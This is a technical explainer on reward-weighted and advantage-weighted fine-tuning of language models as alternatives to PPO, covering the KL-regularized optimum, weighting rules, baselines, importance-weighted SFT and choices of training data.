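# Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted fine-tuning of language models as an alternative to PPO

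## PPO and the supervised methods meant to replace it

Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted fine-tuning train a language model to give responses that score higher on some measure of quality. They use scored responses as training examples and give the better ones more weight, but are otherwise ordinary supervised training. They are usually compared with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which later became the standard way to train chat models on human preferences. PPO works, but it needs careful tuning and several large models in memory. Researchers hoped the supervised methods would provide most of its benefit with a simpler setup.

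### From next-token prediction to RLHF

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$:

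$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum is the log-likelihood of the response. It is at most zero and rises towards zero as the response becomes more probable. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi$ for the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the policy is the language model.

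Supervised fine-tuning adjusts $\theta$ to raise the log-likelihood of good responses to a set of prompts. It weights every example equally and gives the model no signal that one acceptable response is better than another, or that some other response is bad.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that most later work follows, which they used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model is the reference model. Later training starts from it, and researchers measure how far the trained model drifts from it.

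Next they built a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score $r(x, y)$. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the reward model on every pair in each ranking, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds that a person prefers the first response. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. The reward model is only a rough stand-in for people. In a cross-validation test, Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data 69.6% of the time. The contractors themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so much of the error probably reflects plain human disagreement.

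In the last step, the team trained the supervised model with PPO on another 31,000 prompts. These had no human labels because the reward model scored the outputs. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Weighted fine-tuning is meant to replace the PPO step.

### One PPO update

In a PPO update, the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, first generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model then scores each finished response.

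The algorithm then subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the usual arrangement the score arrives at the last token $T$ and the penalty applies at every token:

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t = T]\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Summed over a response and averaged over many sampled responses, the log-ratio estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

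$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty for drifting from the reference model counts against reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response loses half a point of reward if its log-likelihood under the policy is 5 nats higher than under the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

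A reward of 0.7 is good on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so PPO compares the reward with the value, which is the reward the policy can expect to collect from a given point onwards. The advantage is the reward obtained minus the value. PPO trains a second network, the value network or critic, to predict the value at every token, using a squared-error loss. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a response that ends on a reward of 0.73. The value network predicts 0.45 at the first token and 0.71 near the end, so the first token gets an advantage of 0.28 and the late one 0.02. Most implementations smooth these figures with generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the changes in predicted value over the following tokens and discounts later changes, commonly by a factor of 0.95 per token.

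Now the parameters can change. Sampling is slow, so PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. The importance weight corrects for the mismatch:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

An importance weight is the probability of a response or token under the current model divided by its probability under the model treated as its source. In PPO, that source is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which changes with every batch. PPO uses the frozen reference model only in the KL penalty.

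If an importance weight strays far from 1, a single update can wreck the policy. PPO therefore clips it. For one response of $|y|$ tokens the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\Big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. Take a token to which $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gave a probability of 0.20. If its advantage is positive, the loss favours raising that probability as far as 0.24, after which the loss goes flat and the token contributes no gradient. If its advantage is negative, the downward push stops at 0.16. The minimum in the formula covers the awkward case in which updates on other tokens have dragged a good token below 0.16. There the unclipped term applies, and the gradient still pulls the token back up.

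Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robot-control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. A single task made the second average negative, and the policies were networks with only two hidden layers of 64 units, so we can infer little about language models from the size of the gap.

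After one to four gradient steps, the range that Lambert gives as common practice, the algorithm discards the batch and samples again.

### What PPO costs, and what GRPO removes

PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. It trains the policy and the value network at the same time. The value network is often about as large as the policy, but it can be smaller. Ouyang and colleagues initialised theirs from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion.

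PPO also requires choosing $\varepsilon$, $\beta$, the number of gradient steps per batch, the discount in the advantage estimate, the relative weight of the value loss and often a second clipping range for the value predictions. Some implementations also adjust $\beta$ during the run to hit a target KL divergence, which adds further settings. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, criticise PPO for having so many settings and propose a competing method with one main setting. Lambert, who was not proposing a competing method, adds several choices to the list, including how to initialise the value network, which he notes can have a large effect.

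Reinforcement-learning researchers have done some simplifying of their own. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value network. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward takes the place of the predicted value:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

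Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a mathematics problem, and the one correct answer earns 1 while the others earn 0. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales these values. Every token in a response receives that response's rescaled value as its advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's importance weight and clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. It also requires more sampling than PPO. DeepSeekMath used 64 responses per question.

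*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method with no value network, as the default in many projects that train models to reason. A supervised method whose main advantage over PPO is that it needs no value network therefore doesn't have that advantage over GRPO.

### The supervised alternative in one formula

Weighted fine-tuning keeps the loss of supervised training and puts a number in front of each term:

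$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on the reward or advantage of response $i$. Training treats it as a constant, so the gradient flows only through the log-likelihood. If every weight is 1, this is plain supervised fine-tuning. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) sets the weight to $\exp(r/\beta)$, and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) sets it to $\exp(A/\beta)$. Both choices follow from the same trade-off between reward and drift that PPO optimizes.

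Weighted fine-tuning is closer to PPO than the names suggest. If PPO takes a single gradient step per batch, the importance weight is exactly 1, clipping has no effect, and (with the KL penalty already inside the reward) the gradient is the advantage times the gradient of the log-likelihood. This is equivalent to weighted fine-tuning on fresh samples, with weights that may be negative. *DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning, PPO, GRPO and several other methods as one gradient formula, in which only the data source, the reward source and the coefficient on each token differ.

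Three methods have received the most attention, and each handles the weight differently.

- **A-LoL** (Advantage-Leftover Lunch), from Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, multiplies the advantage by a clipped importance weight measured against the reference model, and throws away responses with a negative advantage.
- **RAFT** (Reward rAnked FineTuning), from Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, draws $K$ responses to each prompt and fine-tunes on the one with the highest reward. In effect the weight is 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest.
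- **APA** (Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment), the method of Zhu and colleagues, fits the formula only loosely. It replaces the weighted log-likelihood with a squared error that pulls each token's log-probability towards a target set by its advantage.

RAFT is the clearest example of how the simplification saves memory. Because sampling, scoring and fine-tuning are separate stages, Dong and colleagues can load one model at a time, where PPO typically needs four at once. RAFT does not reduce the compute needed for generation, and it trains on only one of every $K$ responses generated.

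### Fixed data, rounds and online training

The formula leaves open where the responses $y_i$ come from, and on this point the methods differ more than their shared label implies.

Fixed-data training, also called offline training, uses only responses that exist before training begins. These may come from people, another model or the reference model. A-LoL is an offline method. Training in rounds, as in RAFT and APA, means sampling a batch from the current model, training on it, then sampling again from the improved model. Fully online training, as in PPO and GRPO, shortens the rounds until the responses are on-policy, meaning that they come from the current model or a very recent version of it.

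| Method | Data regime | Responses it trains on | What acts on the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed data | Demonstrations | Weight of 1 |
| A-LoL | Fixed data | Existing responses with positive advantage | Advantage × clipped importance weight |
| RAFT | Rounds | Best of $K$ from the current model | 1 for the winner, 0 for the rest |
| APA | Rounds | New samples each round | Squared error towards a target |
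| PPO | Online | New samples each batch | Advantage of either sign, with a clipped importance weight |

Training on fixed data is clearly distinct from training in rounds or online, but the difference between the latter two is a matter of degree. In one set of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, APA and PPO both made two passes over 64 new responses before sampling again, so the algorithms differed in their loss but not in their supply of data. The DeepSeekMath team trained more strictly online, making a single update after each round of sampling. Even in online systems, responses often come from slightly outdated parameters, because large training runs generate text on one set of processors while updating parameters on another.

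The significance of a claim that a supervised method "beats PPO" depends on whether the method still samples during training. If A-LoL beat PPO, a team could skip that sampling altogether. APA still samples in much the same loop as PPO, so a win would show only that its loss works better there.

### What a replacement has to get right

Simplicity alone would not justify giving up PPO. The first criterion for a replacement is stable training, meaning that the reward rises and stays high across random seeds and reasonable settings. Positive weights help because they keep the loss $-w \log \pi$ from falling below zero. With a negative weight, the loss has no lower bound and can keep falling as the model drives the probability of a poor response towards zero.

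The methods can also be compared by how far the model drifts from the reference model, measured as KL divergence in nats, for the reward it gains. PPO explicitly penalizes this drift. The basic weighted objective doesn't, so the drift has to be limited through the weights, early stopping or an added term. RAFT, for example, can subtract the KL penalty from each score before ranking the responses.

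Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Weighted fine-tuning is also at risk because it relies on the same kind of reward model as PPO and inherits the same errors. Fixed data offers some protection, since training can reinforce only existing responses, which a person can inspect beforehand. But if the reward model overrates long answers, those answers will get larger weights even in a fixed dataset, and the fine-tuned model will learn to write them.

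## Turning rewards into training weights

The weight on each log-likelihood determines what the fine-tuned model converges to. The exponential weights $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $\exp(A/\beta)$ come from an exact solution to the trade-off between reward and drift, which supervised training then approximates. A lower bound on the expected reward justifies simpler weights, such as the raw reward or a filter that keeps only good responses.

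### The best policy for a given β

For a single prompt $x$, the aim is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose for now that the policy can be any probability distribution. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's output as it generates, includes a short derivation. It writes both terms as sums over the possible responses, adds a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ to make the probabilities sum to 1, and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero:

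$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \nu = 0$$

So the log-ratio equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

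$Z(x)$ is the normaliser, also called the partition function. The objective is strictly concave, so the maximum is unique. If one response's reward is $\beta$ higher than another's, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. A response that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero probability, however high its reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training directly on preference pairs, reaches the same optimum by rearranging the objective into

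$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best possible score is therefore $\beta \log Z(x)$.

Take a prompt with only four possible responses, and set $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.085 |
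| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.478 | 0.314 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 20.09 | 2.009 | 0.427 |

The products add up to $Z = 4.70$. The mean reward rises from 1.0 to 2.08 at a KL divergence of 0.54 nats, for a score of 1.55. Staying at the reference model would score 1.0. Always answering D would get a reward of 3 at a KL divergence of $\log 10 = 2.30$ nats, for a score of 0.70.

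### From the optimum to a weighted loss

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. The trainable model $\pi_\theta$ can still be fitted to it by minimising the forward KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x)\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first sum doesn't contain $\theta$. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the second leaves

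$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is weighted fine-tuning on samples from the reference model. In the example, 1,000 samples contain about 400 copies of A, each with weight 1, and about 100 copies of D, each with weight 20.09. D makes up 10% of the samples but 43% of the total weight, which matches its probability under the optimal policy.

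PPO has to keep sampling and weighted fine-tuning doesn't because they minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. PPO's original objective is equivalent to minimising $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which averages over the current model's own responses. Weighted fine-tuning minimises the forward version, $\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which averages over $\pi^*$ and can be estimated by reweighting samples from the reference model. Both versions have the same minimum if the model can represent $\pi^*$ exactly. Otherwise, the forward version penalises the model for missing any response that is likely under $\pi^*$, so the fitted model tends to spread its probability more widely. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) uses this kind of variational argument to derive reward-weighted supervised training from the RLHF optimum.

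The derivation also assumes that the reference model generated the responses. If another model $\mu$ generated them, the same weights train the policy toward $\mu(y \mid x)\exp(r/\beta)$, normalised, which keeps it near $\mu$ rather than the reference model. When training runs in rounds, $\mu$ is the latest policy, so the policy can drift further from the original reference model with each round.

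### Where RWR and AWR came from

Reward-weighted regression is older than RLHF and was not originally derived from a KL penalty. Peters and Schaal (2007) developed it in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* so that robot arms could learn motor commands without a model of their own mechanics. They extended a framework by Dayan and Hinton (1997) based on expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between weighting the data and refitting a model to the weighted data. The framework treats reward as an unnormalised probability, so rewards have to be positive. Because the arm's rewards were negative costs with no lower limit, no linear rescaling could make them all positive, but an exponential could.

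Peters and Schaal also re-estimated the temperature of the exponential, which plays the role of $\beta$, at every step. They set it to the weighted average cost, so the weighting grew sharper as the arm improved. On a one-dimensional test problem, learning converged four times faster than with a fixed temperature.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) maximises the expected improvement over the policy that collected the data, subject to a cap on the KL divergence from that policy. Here $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the cap, although Peng and colleagues found that a fixed constant worked well enough. Because the objective is improvement rather than reward, the weight is $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the advantage.

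### What a smaller β does

Lowering $\beta$ moves the optimum towards the best response and concentrates the weight on fewer examples. The four responses give:

| β | Probability of D | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Effective examples per 1,000 | Z with mean-centred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.005 | 990 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 2.08 | 0.54 | 410 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.69 | 1.40 | 172 | 7.29 |
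| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 100 | 49 million |

The effective number of examples is $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. It estimates how many equally weighted examples would give an average with the same noise. Here it can't fall much below 100, because D makes up a tenth of the samples.

Real reward distributions concentrate the weight on fewer examples. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective fraction of a large dataset is $\exp(-\sigma^2/\beta^2)$. That is 37% when $\beta = \sigma$, 1.8% when $\beta = \sigma/2$, and about one example in 8,000 when $\beta = \sigma/3$. It therefore makes sense to choose $\beta$ in units of the reward's standard deviation and to log the effective number of examples during training.

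The problem appeared in two sets of experiments. Zhu and colleagues compared AWR with their own method, APA, and found that AWR's loss exploded at $\beta = 0.1$, so they used $\beta = 1$ instead. Peng and colleagues capped the weights because large ones occasionally made the gradients explode. Capping also changes the target. In the example at $\beta = 1$, a cap of 10 lowers D's share from 43% to 27%, below C's new share of 40%, even though D has the higher reward.

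### Baselines and the normaliser

Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ from every reward for a prompt multiplies all of that prompt's exponential weights by $\exp(-b(x)/\beta)$. The responses keep the same relative weights, so RWR and AWR have the same optimum for a single prompt.

Centred and uncentred weights differ once a dataset has more than one prompt. Suppose a second, easier prompt has four responses with the same reference probabilities and rewards of 5, 6, 7 and 8. At $\beta = 1$, its uncentred weights are $e^5 \approx 148$ times larger than the first prompt's, so in a batch split evenly between the two prompts it gets more than 99% of the total weight. The model then learns almost nothing about the harder prompt. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward gives the two prompts equal weights.

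In Peng and colleagues' experiments with simulated bodies, removing the baseline from AWR noticeably hurt performance. On the HalfCheetah running task, full AWR reached a return of 9,136, compared with 1,400 for RWR. But AWR also reused old samples and had a less noisy estimate of returns, so the gap can't be attributed to the baseline alone. The gap also varied by task. On a humanoid cartwheel, AWR scored 0.78 and RWR scored 0.03, while both scored 0.86 on a dog trotting task.

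A mean baseline corrects for differences in level but not in spread. If a third prompt has rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6, its centred weights average 7.29, against 1.73 for the original prompt, so it still gets about four times the influence. Dividing by the true $Z(x)$ would give every prompt the same total weight. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) states exactly what the mean baseline leaves out. For samples from the reference model, with mean reward $V(x)$:

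$$\beta \log Z(x) = V(x) + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

In the example this is $1.548 = 1 + 0.548$. After centring, $Z$ equals the exponential of the remaining KL term, so it is at least 1.

Most implementations nevertheless set $Z = 1$. Peng and colleagues drop $Z$ between two lines of their derivation. Zhu and colleagues defend the approximation by expanding the exponential. When $A/\beta$ is small, $\exp(A/\beta) \approx 1 + A/\beta$, and advantages average to zero under the policy that defines them, so $Z \approx 1$. They state the condition as $A/\beta$ being small compared with the log-probabilities of tokens, which are often large, but the expansion needs $A/\beta$ to be small compared with 1, which is stricter.

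Including the next term in the expansion gives $Z \approx 1 + \sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the approximation's error is about $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. In the example $\sigma = 1$, so the error at $\beta = 10$ is half a percent, but training with that $\beta$ raises the mean reward only from 1.0 to 1.10. For whole responses, the approximation is accurate mainly when the weights hardly change the model. It is safer for single tokens, as in Zhu and colleagues' setup, because one token usually shifts the expected reward only a little.

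Setting $Z = 1$ does limited harm in weighted fine-tuning. It doesn't change the target for each prompt, but it gives extra influence to prompts whose rewards vary widely. It does more harm in the squared-error losses that APA and its successors use, because there $Z$ is part of the target for each log-probability.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* estimates $Z$ by averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ over $G$ responses to each prompt. This estimate is unbiased, but it depends heavily on rare high rewards when $\beta$ is small. In the example at $\beta = 0.5$, D contributes three quarters of $Z$, but 66% of groups of four don't contain it. With only one response per prompt, the estimate is useless because each weight is divided by itself, so every weight is 1 and the method reduces to plain supervised fine-tuning.

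Some methods avoid estimating $Z$. Because $Z$ depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference model, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each reward with its quantile in that distribution. If rewards have no ties, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $Z$ becomes $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ for every prompt. Methods that train on pairs of responses don't need $Z$. As *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains, it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, but with single scored responses it remains and has to be learned.

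### Four weight rules compared

Exponential weights are only one option. Applied to the same four responses, the common rules lead to these targets:

| Rule | Target for A, B, C, D | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Add a constant to all rewards | Multiply all rewards by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.61 | Target changes | Only the step size changes |
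| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.09, 0.17, 0.31, 0.43 | 2.08 | 0.54 | No change within a prompt | Same as dividing β by the constant |
| Positive advantage only | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.26 | No change if the baseline moves too | Only the step size changes |
| Best of 4 | 0.03, 0.21, 0.42, 0.34 | 2.08 | 0.59 | No change | No change |

Weighting by **raw reward** is the most fragile rule, because the weights depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 9 to every reward doesn't change which responses are better, but it makes the weights 9, 10, 11 and 12. The target is then almost the same as the reference model, with a mean reward of 1.10 on the original scale. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) weights simulated conversations by raw reward and discusses the same problem with an example where rewards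 lie between 9 and 10. It proposes subtracting each prompt's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts all prompts on one scale and reduced noise in its experiments, but it makes some weights negative, which leaves the loss without a lower bound.

Exponential weights depend on the scale of the rewards, although adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the relative weights of its responses unchanged. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A new reward model with a wider range of scores can therefore make training much more aggressive with no change to the settings. Peters and Schaal's re-estimated temperature avoids this because it scales with the costs.

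**Positive advantage only.** The weight is the advantage if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A-LoL combines this rule with an importance weight. The baseline now matters even within one prompt, because it determines which responses get a nonzero weight. With the correct baseline of 1, B gets no weight. If the estimate is 0.5 too low, B makes up 21% of the target. Prompts with a wide spread of rewards again count for more, and a prompt whose responses all score the same contributes nothing.

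**Keeping the best of K.** Each prompt contributes one training example, the highest-reward response of the $K$ sampled. Only the order of the rewards matters, so subtracting a baseline or applying any other increasing transformation has no effect. The drawback is that a response that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 3. $K$ replaces $\beta$ in controlling how far the model moves from its starting point, and a larger $K$ moves it further.

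Best of 4 and the exponential rule reach nearly the same mean reward in the example, but the exponential rule drifts less. This follows from the derivation, which shows that no other distribution can reach the same mean reward at a lower KL divergence. The positive-advantage rule reaches a mean reward of 2.50 at 1.26 nats, while exponential weights with $\beta \approx 0.64$ would reach it at 1.06 nats. However, these figures assume a perfect fit and unlimited samples, and a slightly less efficient rule may be easier to run on a small, noisy dataset.

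### Why training on filtered data works

Filters have a justification of their own. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that supervised training on successful responses maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. That objective is plain expected reward, with no KL penalty. They rewrite it as an average over the reference model's responses, using the importance weight $\rho = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$:

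$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho R]$$

For any positive number, $\rho \geq 1 + \log \rho$. As long as $R$ is never negative,

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R\,(1 + \log \rho)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

If $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the failures drop out, leaving the ordinary supervised objective on the successes. With graded rewards, the objective is the raw-reward rule, which Mukherjee and colleagues justify with the same inequality. The guarantee does not hold for their standardised rewards, because these can be negative.

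At the start of training, $\rho = 1$, and the bound equals the true objective and has the same gradient, so the first step of filtered supervised training is a policy-gradient step. Any policy that raises the bound above its starting value also improves the true reward. The gap between the bound and the true objective widens as the model moves away from its starting policy. It is largest for successful responses whose probability has fallen far below its starting value. At $\rho = 0.1$, the inequality replaces 0.1 with −1.3, and the replacement falls without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero.

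Qin and Springenberg illustrate the drawback with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. A reference policy that picks at random earns 0.75 on average. One third of its successes come from the left lever, so a model trained on those successes pulls left a third of the time and earns 5/6 on average. The best policy always pulls right and earns 1. The supervised bound rules out that policy because it assigns an infinite penalty to dropping any action that has ever succeeded.

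Their remedy, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), introduces an auxiliary distribution $q$ and applies the inequality to $\pi_\theta/q$ instead:

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,R \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't depend on $\theta$. The bound is now tight where $\pi_\theta = q$, so Qin and Springenberg set $q$ to a slightly older copy of the model and update it during training. If the lever model trains fully between updates, its probability of pulling left falls from 1/3 to 1/5 to 1/9 and on towards zero. The importance weights approximate fresh sampling from the improved model, but they can only reweight responses already in the dataset.

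The weights can also become very large. If the newer model makes each token in a 1,000-token response 1% more likely than the reference model does, the weight for the whole response is about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip or smooth the weights, which limits how far $q$ can move from the reference model but loosens the bound.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained with iw-SFT on 1,000 curated reasoning traces, scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% with plain supervised training on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, iw-SFT scored 64.1% and plain training 60.6%. Their scores on the MATH500 benchmark were almost equal. The experiment also follows the theory only loosely. Another model had written the traces and its probabilities weren't available, so the importance weights used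 the starting model's probabilities instead. In the paper's robot-control tests, iw-SFT showed smaller gains over training in which better examples appeared more often.

Results from other groups are less favourable to importance weighting without a limit on drift. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared iw-SFT with its own method, which behaved similarly during training but finished with better results. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), a related method that weights each demonstration by the model's current probability of producing it. The paper proved that DFT has a tighter bound than plain supervised training, but also found a feedback loop in which the model concentrates on examples to which it already assigns high probability, and the effective number of examples shrinks.

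On medical questions, with 10,000 training examples, DFT lowered the average accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 31.4% to 29.2%, while plain supervised training raised it to 33.4%. DFT with a KL penalty reached 42.0%. In mathematics, with a different model, DFT did nearly as well without the penalty (27.8%) as with it (28.8%). A tighter bound can therefore help a great deal or make the model worse, depending on the task.

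## Choosing where the training responses come from

Weights determine how much each response counts, but they can't add responses that the dataset doesn't contain. A team can train on an existing dataset, on one large batch of samples from the reference model, or on small batches sampled repeatedly from the model as it trains.

Using an existing dataset avoids generating new responses. The dataset may contain better responses than the reference model could produce, and people can check it before training starts. However, training then keeps the policy near the source of the responses, not near the reference model. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on each kind of data. The model averaged 47.3% on seven benchmarks after training on a public set of 10,000 mathematics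 preferences that it had not generated, and 51.8% after training on its own samples. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so the origin of the text probably explains only part of the gap.

Sampling one large batch from the reference model matches the assumption behind the exponential weights. Generation can run in parallel before training begins, and a team can reuse the samples to test different values of β or different losses. However, the batch contains only what the reference model produces in a limited number of attempts.

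Sampling repeatedly in small batches removes that limit, because the responses come from the policy as it improves. Some methods depend on fresh samples, and APA failed when its developers ran it on fixed data. Fresh samples may also help the model retain earlier skills. But each round requires generating new responses, and the training system has to keep copying updated parameters to the model that generates them.

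Teams can also choose an option between online and fixed-data training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varies how many updates the trained model receives before its weights are copied to the model that generates responses. Copying the weights after every update gives online training, and never copying them gives fixed-data training. The paper's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include intermediate settings of 5, 10 and 100 updates.

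### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the training responses include the good ones. If the reference model writes a good response to some prompt with probability $p$, the chance that at least one appears among $K$ samples is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each sample has a $p = 1\%$ chance of being good, the chance of getting at least one good response is 8% with 8 samples, 15% with 16 and 72% with 128. At $p = 0.1\%$, it is only 12% even with 128 samples. No choice of β helps with prompts that have no good response among their samples.

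Real prompts vary widely in difficulty, so coverage improves more slowly than the formula suggests for any single $p$. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often groups of sampled attempts at mathematics problems contained no success. The share was 11.5% with 4 attempts per problem, 5.8% with 16 and 2.0% with 128. Larger groups were also more likely to contain both successes and failures for the weights to distinguish. This was true of 35.5% of the groups of 4 and 85.3% of the groups of 128.

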